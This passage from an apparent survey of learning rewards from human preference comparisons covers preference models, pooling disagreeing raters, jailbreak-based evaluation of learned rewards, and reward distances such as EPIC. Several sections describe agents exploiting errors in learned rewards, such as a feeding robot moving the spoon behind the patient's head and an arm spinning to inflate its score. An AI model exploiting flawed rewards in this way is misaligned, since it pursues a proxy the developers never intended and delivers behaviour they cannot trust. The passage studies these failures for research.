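Regret was harder to apply, however. In the new game, people trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return, and they rated themselves less able to work out the quantity they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). The researchers suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired them out. Regret training also had less room to improve people's answers, because the control group's answers already matched regret fairly well.

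A fifth experiment added randomness, which let the researchers separate regret from *change in expected return*, the partial return plus the value of the final state minus the value of the starting state. Without randomness, this is regret with the sign reversed, but in a random environment it also includes luck. In the gamble, winning 11 changes the expected return by +10.5 and losing changes it by −10.5, although both clips have a regret of 0.

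The new map had tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel chosen at random. Each group of ten people answered one of three questions: the neutral question, the question about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The last was meant to encourage judgement by change in expected return. Neither reworded question made answers fit its intended model significantly better. The "start with" question instead moved answers significantly closer to the regret model, as measured by the loss. People's answers depend on the wording, but it's hard to predict how.

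The researchers also fitted rewards to the answers and counted how often the resulting policies were near-optimal. Steering people towards a preference model usually improved the results when the program used the same model to learn. The clearest exception was in the same game, where people trained to judge by partial return followed that model more closely than the control group did, but their answers produced worse rewards.

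The likely cause is the constant that partial return leaves undetermined. Most of the clips came from random moves, and few pairs included a clip that ended early. Adding 50 such pairs with synthetic answers improved the learned rewards. The learned reward can therefore be worse even when people's preferences follow the assumed model more closely, if the dataset lacks comparisons that the model needs.

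The smaller effects are uncertain. In every experiment except the first, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests also treated answers as independent, although each person gave about 50, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the results.

The researchers also excluded many participants, and the rates were uneven. In the same-game training experiment, they excluded people who failed comprehension or attention checks: 9 of the 19 in the control group, 9 of the 19 trained on partial return, and only 1 of the 11 trained on regret. In the rewording experiment, they excluded 33 of 60 people. The remaining participants understood the reward unusually well, so ordinary annotators might respond differently.

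### Other models of what people judge

*Contrastive preference learning* keeps the regret model without computing optimal values. Hejna and colleagues derived the method in 2023, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. It uses a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping some randomness in its policy. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action equals a constant α times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy takes that action. The preference model can therefore use α times the policy's log-probability in place of the advantage.

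Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, treat partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models and use contrastive preference learning for regret. Without an extra regularizing factor, each clip has the score:

score(σ) = Σ γᵗ · α · log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The program puts the scores of the two clips into the logistic rule and adjusts the policy π to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For example, with α and γ both equal to 1, a policy might take the two actions in the first clip with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the two in the second with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.72 and 0.20, so the predicted probability of preferring the first clip is 0.72 / 0.92 = 0.78. Wilson and colleagues' 2012 model also based preferences on a policy.

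The program learns a policy directly from comparisons, without reinforcement learning. It produces no reward function, so researchers can score the agent's behaviour but can't compare a learned reward with the true one. Knox and colleagues note that a learned reward may carry over better when the environment changes, so developers may also lose that advantage.

Other models also assume that people look beyond the end of a clip, but don't assume that people know the optimal policy. Marklund and Van Roy proposed one in 2024, based on what they call the *bootstrapped return*. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, it is closely related to change in expected return, but the values it uses need not come from an optimal policy, and the person need not know how the environment works. Two people with the same reward function could therefore prefer different clips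 because they expect different things to happen next.

*SP3O* takes a position between partial return and regret. It assumes that people add up the discounted rewards in a clip and then estimate how the policy they are watching would do from there. For a clip of L steps, the score is:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²rₗ₋₁ + γᴸ⁻¹Q̂(sₗ, aₗ)

The last term, Q̂, is the person's estimate of the return from the final step onwards under the current policy, which may be wrong. In the example of the robot five moves from its charger, suppose there is no discounting and the current policy heads straight for the charger after the clip. The approaching clip then scores −5 and the retreating clip −9, a difference of 4, as in the regret model. If the policy instead takes twice as many moves as needed after the clip, the scores are −8 and −16, and the difference grows to 8.

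Unlike regret, this score also depends on where a clip starts. If one robot goes from three moves away from the charger to one, and another goes from eight to six, both act optimally, so the regret model predicts a tie. Under the *SP3O* model, with a policy that continues straight to the charger, the scores are −3 and −8, so 99 per cent of the time people should pick the robot that started closer. The model therefore predicts that people will favour clips with lucky starting positions, which the contractors in 2017 were told to ignore.

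The model also affects how long clips should be. An error in the person's estimate matters less at the end of a longer clip, because the estimate is discounted more. With γ = 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.96 after 5 steps and 0.61 after 50. But for the same total viewing time, longer clips mean fewer comparisons and a noisier result. In an experiment with a simulated cheetah, the best clip length increased with the number of steps the oracle could view, as this trade-off predicts.

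*SP3O* trains a policy without learning a reward. On three simulated robots, it outperformed three other such methods in the longest episodes, for at least one choice of clip length. However, a program supplied all the preferences. It used the benchmark's reward, and it used the actual rewards that followed each clip in place of a person's estimate. It also answered each query 50 times so that the algorithm could estimate the preference probability. The results show that the algorithm works when the answers follow its preference model, but they don't test whether people judge clips this way.

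## Comparisons pooled from people with different rewards

Partial return, regret and the other preference models all describe how one person with one reward would answer. Developers usually pool answers from many people and fit a single reward to them. If those people have different rewards, the fitted reward combines them, often without anyone having chosen how.

Suppose 51 per cent of raters prefer clip A to clip B by 1 unit of reward, and 49 per cent prefer B by 10. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 51 per cent of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them scores A higher by ln(0.51 / 0.49) = 0.04. But B's average reward across raters is higher by 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1 = 4.39 units.

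With logistic noise, the first group picks A only 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. A's share falls to 37 per cent and the model now scores B higher, though by 0.52 rather than the true average of 4.39. Noise doesn't always correct the order. If 60 per cent preferred A by 3 and 40 per cent preferred B by 10, A would still win 57 per cent of the noisy comparisons, although B would be better by 2.2 on average. *The Sign Estimator* shows that, in general, the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

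These averages assume that a unit of reward means the same to every rater. Choices alone can't confirm this, since they don't separate the scale of a person's rewards from the randomness, or temperature, of their choices.

Pooling can also produce a cycle. Suppose three raters rank three clips as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every clip wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score, as it would if the raters had tossed coins. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and its average loss is 0.69. Predicting the observed two thirds would reduce the loss to 0.64.

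One person can have cyclic preferences too, as the Hopper instructions showed. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say such cycles arise because different attributes decide different comparisons. They describe an alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Always choosing A would lose to C two thirds of the time, but choosing each clip a third of the time breaks even against all of them. Nash learning uses the preference probabilities directly, so they don't have to come from a reward function.

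### The voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the standard fit combines conflicting answers. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the learned reward, such as the rater's identity, a passing error or the instructions the rater received. They prove that the fitted scores rank options by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others.

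The theorem assumes unlimited answers, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each option any score. Under these assumptions, fitting the model adjusts each option's score until its predicted number of wins matches the actual number, so options with more wins get higher scores.

With two options, this is a majority vote. With more, the order of A and B can depend on what else the raters see. Suppose the experimenters add a clip C. The 51 per cent rank the clips A, B, C, and the 49 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each clip wins, first with honest answers and then if the first group pretends to prefer C to B:

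| Clip | Wins with honest answers | Wins if the first group misreports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| B | 74.5% | 49.0% |
| C | 24.5% | 50.0% |

When all raters answer honestly, B gets the highest learned reward, although most raters prefer A to B. The first group gets A to the top by misreporting its preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters of language models also have an incentive to misreport.

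The Borda count scores an option by its position in each rater's ranking, not by how much the rater likes it. A strong preference for B over A carries extra weight only if the rater places other options between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though the few who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. The researchers also point out that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

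The learned order does match average utility if hidden context adds only independent random error with the same distribution for every option, as in Thurstone's simplest model. But in general, no algorithm can recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. For example, if the 49 per cent preferred B by 1 instead of 10, their noiseless answers would be the same, but A would have the higher average.

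*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note that it is unclear whether either kind of method satisfies users even on average.

A pooled reward preserves what everyone agrees on. Lin and Brown prove that if all raters consider unsafe behaviour bad enough to outweigh any other difference, the pooled reward ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. They also prove that a large enough group determines the entire ranking. In the three-clip example, the group that ranks A first needs more than two thirds of the answers to do this. When Lin and Brown had one simulated group supply ten times as many preferences as the others, the learned reward still favoured safe trajectories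 but overvalued those the majority liked.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the program learn a distribution of scores for each option, so that developers can at least see where hidden context matters. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is:

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

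Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's model without the assumption that all standard deviations are equal. For means of 1 and 0, the probability is 0.76 if both standard deviations are 1, and 0.59 if both are 3. A categorical version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

The formula treats the two scores as independent draws, although the same rater judges both options. The method can therefore show that scores vary, but it doesn't sort raters into groups.

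A simulation shows the kind of case the new method is meant to find. Each option is a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 have a utility equal to their number, while the rest have a utility of either double their number or zero, with equal probability. The option 0.9 therefore has an average utility of 0.9, but it wins only half of its comparisons, while 0.79 wins 89 per cent. The standard fit followed the Borda count and undervalued the uncertain options. The new method correctly gave them wide distributions.

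The main experiment used Anthropic's published human comparisons of chatbot responses. For half of the comparisons, raters were asked to pick the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half, the more harmless one. The input to the learned reward didn't include which instruction the raters had been given.

The researchers then tested each learned reward on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward scored the harmful response above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on harmless prompts, it scored the response that raters found more helpful above the other.

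| Training data | Learned reward | Helpfulness accuracy | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Standard | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmless | Standard | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | Standard | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Both | Mean and variance | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Both | Mean and variance, cautious | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Both | Categorical | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Both | Categorical, cautious | 66.2% | 13.4% |

The cautious versions score a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 scores about −5, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores about −0.2. This penalizes responses that are helpful but harmful, because the two kinds of rater disagree about them. When scored by the mean, the new rewards did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one.

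The method also detected the mixture. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpful data and 77% for the harmless data, but only 53% for both together. The categorical version showed the same pattern, with 63%, 53% and 41%.

This experiment had no known true reward. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot on the learned rewards, so the results show how the rewards rank given responses, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

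### Recovering the separate rewards

If raters split evenly between two clips, they may all be guessing, half may firmly prefer one clip and half the other, or the form may have made them choose when they had no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way answers can't distinguish these cases.

Asking each rater the same question twice distinguishes firm disagreement from guessing. If half the raters firmly prefer one segment and half firmly prefer the other, two randomly chosen raters give different answers half the time, but nobody contradicts their own earlier answer. If everyone guesses, raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Letting raters decline to choose reveals the third case. The proof assumes that a repeated answer depends only on the rater's stable preferences and fresh noise, so a guess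 could look like a firm view if the rater remembers it and repeats it. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data.

Recovering each group's reward is harder. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of known features and that each rater has their own weights. If half the raters have weights β and the other half have −β, every pair of options splits the answers evenly, whatever β is. So with one two-way comparison per rater, even infinitely many raters can't reveal the distribution of weights.

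Choices among three options can reveal such a split among raters. Suppose half the raters like speed and half dislike it, and they choose among a slow, a medium and a fast clip by the logistic rule. If each step up in speed is worth 1 unit to one group and −1 to the other, 24 per cent of raters pick the medium clip. If each step is worth 3 and −3, 5 per cent pick it, and if nobody cares about speed, a third pick it. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one favourite from each rater, without a full ranking, is enough in general, provided the options vary sufficiently and don't depend on who is choosing.

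Raheja and Pochhi state that rankings of three or more options are necessary, but the original result is narrower. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that many varied two-way comparisons from one known person determine that person's weights, although more features require more comparisons.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if there are exactly two types of rater and at least five items, even anonymous two-way comparisons almost always determine both types' scores. Five items give ten pairwise frequencies for nine unknowns (four relative scores for each type, plus one type's share of the raters), while four items give only six frequencies for seven unknowns. The exceptions to the result, which include the two equal groups with opposite weights, have zero probability if the scores and group sizes are drawn at random.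 The proof assumes the exact frequencies are known, so it doesn't show how many answers a developer would need.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated raters, who each answered once and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each rater's personality and training a separate language model for each personality. Replacing two-way with three-way choices raised accuracy from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0 to 58.4 per cent for the other, but lowered it slightly for the third. Models trained with the raters' personalities known reached 71 to 77 per cent. A three-way choice also carries more information than a two-way one, which may account for part of the gain.

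### One reward per teacher

Developers can avoid this problem if they record who gave each answer. Raters in a study can also be "diverse" without having different rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 annotators who all judged by the same true reward and differed only in how they erred, for example in how short-sighted they were. Their method pulls unreliable answers towards a common signal, which makes sense if there is one true reward to recover.

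In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave their synthetic teachers different rewards. In a running task, one teacher gave speed a weight of 0.6 and saving energy 0.4, and the other reversed the weights. The program fitted a separate reward to each teacher's answers and trained six policies, each with a different balance between the teachers.

Adikari and colleagues scored the policies by each teacher's true return and also compared the learned rewards directly with the true ones. The rank correlation over individual states was 0.945 for a hopping robot, 0.710 for the running robot and 0.520 for a robot arm closing a drawer. A separate measure of agreement on whole trajectories gave 0.856, 0.898 and 0.347, in the same order.

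An agent trained on one reward fitted to all the teachers' answers made little progress, but so did an agent trained on the average of the separately learned rewards. Pooling the answers therefore can't be the whole explanation. In the running task, the average of the two true rewards weights speed and energy equally, which ought to be a reasonable goal for both teachers. The scoring also favoured the new method, because it gave each teacher the score of the best of six policies for that teacher, while the two averaging methods had only one policy each. Since different policies could produce the two teachers' scores, high scores for both don't show that any single policy satisfied both.

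The researchers also acted as two teachers, one who preferred fast running and one who preferred calm movement, and answered 200 queries as each. They show the resulting gaits in pictures and have no true reward to score them against.

A developer who learns separate rewards must still decide how to combine them. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy that minimizes the largest regret of any group. In the opening example, the second group loses 10 units if the policy always chooses A, and the first group loses 1 if it always chooses B. If it chooses A one time in eleven, both groups lose about 0.91 on average.

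### When there may be no reward to recover

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether even one person's preferences come from a reward. They accept that a reward function is useful because it is compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation, whereas a reward function can score behaviour that nobody has compared. A pooled reward is useful for the same reason, even if it matches no individual rater.

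Tan and colleagues object that a person's values may not fit on one scale. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without finding the two equally good. A slightly higher income in the second country would improve that option, yet they might still be unable to choose. A reward function cannot represent this by scoring the options as tied, because the democracy would have to equal the second country both with and without the extra income. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which people did have such gaps in their preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

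They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice. In their account, a person first judges the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weighs those judgements against each other where possible, and then decides. A comparison records the decision but not the reasons, which makes it hard to predict what the person would want in an unfamiliar case. The delivery experiments partly fit this account, since changing the question changed people's answers even though they had all learned the same reward.

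More flexible models can use a vector of rewards to keep the standards separate, or a range of utilities to leave some options unranked. But a utility function with no restrictions can explain any behaviour by giving the highest value to exactly what the person did, so it predicts nothing.

Tan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. The delivery task qualified because the researchers had put a dollar price on every outcome. Nobody has set such prices for a general-purpose assistant. Tan and colleagues propose that it follow standards for its role that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

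## Learned rewards that fail to train a new agent

A learned reward can be bad because raters disagree, but it can also be bad when every answer comes from the same true reward. The rollout method often fails to detect this because it usually scores the agent that trained alongside the learned reward.

In the 2017 training loop, new clips show what the agent currently does, so the person can correct the learned reward when it overrates something the agent has started doing. Errors about behaviour the agent never tries go uncorrected. Suppose the robot on the grid has already settled on a good route, and the program then gives the top-left corner a very high reward by mistake. The robot no longer goes there, so no clip shows the corner and the robot's true return stays high. A new robot trained on the same reward starts by moving at random, so it will find the corner and stay there.

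### Freezing the reward and starting again

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for such errors by freezing the learned reward, training a freshly initialised agent on it, and measuring its true return. They call the original agent the *sampler* and the new one the *relearner*. Ibarz and colleagues had already frozen learned rewards in a few Atari games, but McKinney and colleagues also investigated why relearning fails. In their experiments, a program answered the preference queries by applying the logistic rule to the true reward, which was also used to score both agents.

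One task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. McKinney and colleagues varied only how much total training the sampler received while the comparisons came in, up to 8 million steps. With more training, the samplers earned a higher true return, but the relearners earned a lower one. This held across ten learned rewards for each amount of training, with five relearners for each reward. They plot the drop but don't give a figure for it.

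They suspect that the clips showed too little poor running. In a training run with 8 million steps, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards, while in one with 1 million steps they covered the whole range. The reward learned in the longer run would then have been based on little evidence about how a clumsy runner becomes competent. It might rate good running highest but give an untrained agent no guidance.

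Learned rewards fail differently in the other main task. A wall with a narrow gap splits a 20 by 20 grid into an inside and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed inside, so few clips showed the outside room, and the neural network sometimes gave squares there a higher reward than any square inside. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. Poor training can't explain these results, because the researchers computed each relearner's policy directly from the frozen reward.

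When the learned reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' own performance barely changed, so scoring only the samplers would have hidden the benefit. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each network's error on an unseen square has a standard deviation of 1, and a square needs an error of +2 to look better than anything inside. A single network makes such an error on about 2.3 per cent of the roughly 200 squares outside, or four or five squares. The average of five independent networks makes one on about four squares in a million. Real networks fitted to the same answers share some mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller.

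On a 10 by 10 grid with one rewarded corner, however, more sampler training caused no significant drop in the relearners' returns. All these tasks have simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues caution that what helped in them may not help in larger tasks.

A developer who needs only one agent in one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method learns a policy rather than a reward. A developer who later wants to train a different kind of agent, or use a stronger algorithm, needs a reward that works by itself.

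### Accurate rewards and bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) collected all their comparisons before training any agent on the learned reward. They compared whole trajectories from an expert agent that took random actions between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, and a program ranked the trajectories by the true reward. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 pairs among 324 trajectories. They tested each learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, then trained agents on it, with three runs per task.

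In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two tasks, a simulated robot either feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | True return: trained on learned reward | True return: trained on true reward | Success: learned reward | Success: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
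| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

A low true return could also mean that the learning algorithm failed to maximize the learned reward. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both agents. In Feeding, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 277, while the far better agent trained on the true reward scored only 124. The worse agent also scored higher on the other two tasks. The agents had learned to score well on the learned reward, so the low true returns were due to errors in that reward.

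On HalfCheetah, the same check suggested that the learning algorithm was at fault. With the largest dataset, the agent trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward, while the agent trained on the learned reward scored 191, so the learned reward ranked the two correctly. The true reward on that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the program received as an input.

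The Feeding reward failed because nearly every trajectory in the data approached the mouth from the front. On that path, a spoon 10 centimetres from the mouth scores higher than one 30 centimetres away, whether the reward is for being close to the mouth or for being as far as possible toward the back of the head. The two rewards rank clips differently only when the spoon goes past the mouth, and the data had few such clips. The program learned something like the second reward, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

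In Reacher, the learned reward received 13 numbers at each step, of which 8 had no effect on the true reward, including the joints' angles and speeds. In the training data, faster arms happened to have slightly higher true rewards, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. The agent then folded its arm and spun far faster than any arm in the data, so speed added a lot to its learned reward despite the small weight. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of these distracting inputs the researchers removed.

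Removing distractors didn't fix Feeding, where the misleading input was relevant to the task. It didn't fix Itch scratching either, even with more data and a larger network. Performance on Itch scratching rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully. Missing inputs can be as harmful as misleading ones. In one version of Feeding, the learned reward led to 97 per cent success, but hiding the food from the reward model cut this to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing the food.

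### What accuracy on held-out pairs measures

Fitting the reward to more comparisons sometimes made it more accurate but produced a worse policy. In Reacher, increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the answers, some of the resulting rewards were at least as accurate as those fitted to perfect answers, but agents trained on them performed much worse.

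A learned reward's accuracy is measured on the pairs that the experimenters sampled, but training an agent changes which behaviour occurs. Even within the sample, an error that an agent will exploit can have little effect on accuracy. Suppose a learned reward ranks 1,000 clips correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. That clip appears in only 0.2 per cent of all possible pairs, so the accuracy is 99.8 per cent, but an agent that maximizes this reward will copy the worst clip. Errors about behaviour that no clip shows don't lower the accuracy at all.

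A learned reward can also fail when it is used for planning, without training a policy. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) planned with a frozen learned reward. At each step, their program generated 256 noisy variations of a plan from an agent that imitates demonstrations, and favoured those with the highest learned reward. For a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, they fitted the reward to 300 pairs that one of them had labelled without knowing the true returns. The reward was 97 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, the highest of any they trained. When the planner followed it closely, the drawer opened in none of 20 runs, and the true return was 216. The imitating agent alone opened the drawer every time, with a true return of 898.

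The 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart seem to explain much of this failure. With all 300 pairs in their true order, the planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but with only the other 245 in their true order, it never did. A planner chooses among small variations of one plan, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find hardest.

Accuracy can also understate how good a learned reward is. On a hopping robot, the learned reward had a 0.08 correlation with the true reward over single steps in the labelled data, but 0.66 over the planner's candidate plans. By contrast, a drawer reward fitted to 500 synthetic answers had an accuracy of 88 per cent but a correlation of 0.07 over candidate plans. Still, in small control experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025), more accurate rewards generally trained better agents, although the differences were often within the margin of error.

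### When a low error is informative

A low error on the comparisons says something about a policy only if the comparisons cover what that policy does. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact for a fixed set of comparisons between whole trajectories. Take a good policy and a reference policy. For any candidate reward, two errors matter:

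- how far it underestimates the good policy's advantage in return over the reference policy;
- its typical (root-mean-square) error about the differences in return between the compared trajectories.

The coverage coefficient C compares how much a reward underrates the good policy with its typical error on the compared pairs, and is the largest such ratio over all candidate rewards. If C is 2, a reward that is typically off by 0.1 on the pairs can underrate the good policy by at most 0.2. If the data leave out something essential to the good policy, C can be infinite, and a low error on the pairs then puts no limit on how much the reward underrates that policy. The number of comparisons needed grows with C².

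This covers only one kind of mistake, since the learned reward might still overrate a different policy that is absent from the data. The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues therefore keeps every reward that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy whose worst case across those rewards is best. Without such caution, the data must cover more. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves, for language models, that methods which learn only from a fixed set of comparisons need it to cover every possible response, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model needs coverage only near that model. Staying close is hard to enforce, however. When Tien and colleagues used a second network to penalize unfamiliar behaviour, the agent exploited that network's errors too.

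Having every action in the data also isn't enough. Suppose an agent chooses a or b and then c or d, and the trajectories contain only the combinations ac and bd. Each action appears half the time. If people prefer ac by 1, then a might be better than b by 3 and c worse than d by 2, which makes ad best. Or a might be worse than b by 2 and c better than d by 3, which makes bc best. Comparisons between ac and bd can't distinguish these cases, however many are collected. Zhan and colleagues prove that, in general, covering single steps doesn't guarantee a good policy, even when the reward is a sum over steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee based on step coverage, which must therefore rest on further assumptions. In the example, varying the two choices independently would help because the data would then include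 ad and bc.

### Collecting better comparisons

Collecting comparisons of the trajectories an agent produces under the learned reward sometimes helps. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 synthetic comparisons in a drawer task on the planner's own trajectories, which raised its true return from 504 to 834. When they also penalized plans on which five reward networks disagreed, the return reached 975, about as good as with 2,000 comparisons from the original data. Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the latest policy's trajectories in 50 rounds, but the policy still did badly, and it isn't clear why, since the error on held-out pairs stayed very low.

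Other researchers look for examples of bad behaviour, which successful demonstrations leave out. *Position* (2026) argues for this approach in robotics generally. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses about 100,000 recordings of real robots, in which people and a language model marked the moments when a task stalled, went backwards or recovered. If a cup slips from the gripper, for example, the state after the drop should score lower than the state before it. On four simulated tasks, adding these comparisons between states in the same trajectory to the training data produced better policies than adding preferences between whole trajectories. On real robots, 30 minutes of training gave 60 per cent success on insertion tasks, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier learned reward.

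A program can also pick questions that would distinguish between the remaining plausible rewards. Yang and colleagues ask about policies that might each be optimal and whose merits vary most across those rewards. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the statistics of experimental design to choose pairs in batches, so that several people can answer at once. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) changes the environment as well as the trajectories. With ten simulated users, its method reduced the error in the learned reward by 84 and 97 per cent on two tasks compared with the best alternative, but policy accuracy rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points. Much of the error it removed evidently had little effect on which actions were best.

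Another approach is to ask people to explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses these short explanations to separate the features that mattered from those that only correlated with them. The explanation "the spoon got closer to the mouth" rules out the joint angles as the reason, but it may not resolve the confusion between closer and further back.

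Developers can also check a reward before training on it, using behaviour from the agent they are about to train. *CriticHack* (2026) shows that a rising success rate isn't enough to validate a reward. When a robot policy trained on a learned visual reward to open a drawer, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object. Suppose a success scores 0.9, handling the wrong object 0.6 and touching nothing 0.1. Training makes both successes and wrong-object attempts more common, in place of attempts that touch nothing, even though the reward ranks all three correctly. Developers can predict this from the scores of the untrained policy's own attempts alone.

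Bakshi and Bose used a similar check to decide how far to trust the reward. They ranked 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans and let the planner follow the learned reward only as closely as the reward's accuracy on those pairs justified. With rankings from the true return, the planner succeeded in every run on two robot-arm tasks, and it did not use the reward fitted to human answers at all. When the person who had labelled the training pairs also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner followed the reward too closely and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other researcher ranked them.

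## Distances between reward functions: a maze and random decision problems

A learned reward can be accurate on held-out pairs, and the agent trained alongside it can behave well, even though a new agent trained on it would fail. Researchers who know the true reward can instead compare the two reward functions directly. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed what they believe was the first way to do this without training a policy. Later researchers have found faults in it and suggested replacements.

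### Two ways the rollout method misleads

Gleave and colleagues point out that the rollout method can produce a *false negative*, in which a good reward fails the test. This happens when the learning algorithm fails to maximize the reward, so the policy's true return is low.

A *false positive* is a bad reward that passes the test. Suppose an agent can go to A, B or C, and the user likes A best and C least. The learned reward also ranks A first, but it ranks C above B. In the test environment, the agent goes to A and gets a perfect score. If something later blocks the way to A, it goes to C instead of B.

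Researchers can check for a false negative by scoring the trained agents with the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did. A false positive is harder to find. Training more agents in the test environment won't reveal it, because they can all reach A.

Training is also slow. Gleave and colleagues estimated that the rollout method would take over four hours for 25 comparisons between simple rewards, while a quick version of their own method took 17 seconds.

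### Building the EPIC distance

The average difference between two rewards' values is a poor measure of the distance between them, though it is the simplest. Doubling a reward or adding potential shaping can make this difference large without changing the best behaviour. The difference can also be tiny between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a reward multiplied by a very small number and the negative of that scaled reward.

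Gleave and colleagues' distance, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), is the same whether or not someone has shaped or rescaled the rewards. Its calculation starts by removing any shaping. For each *transition*, which consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, the program replaces the reward with a canonical value:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·E[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ·E[R(S, A, S′)]

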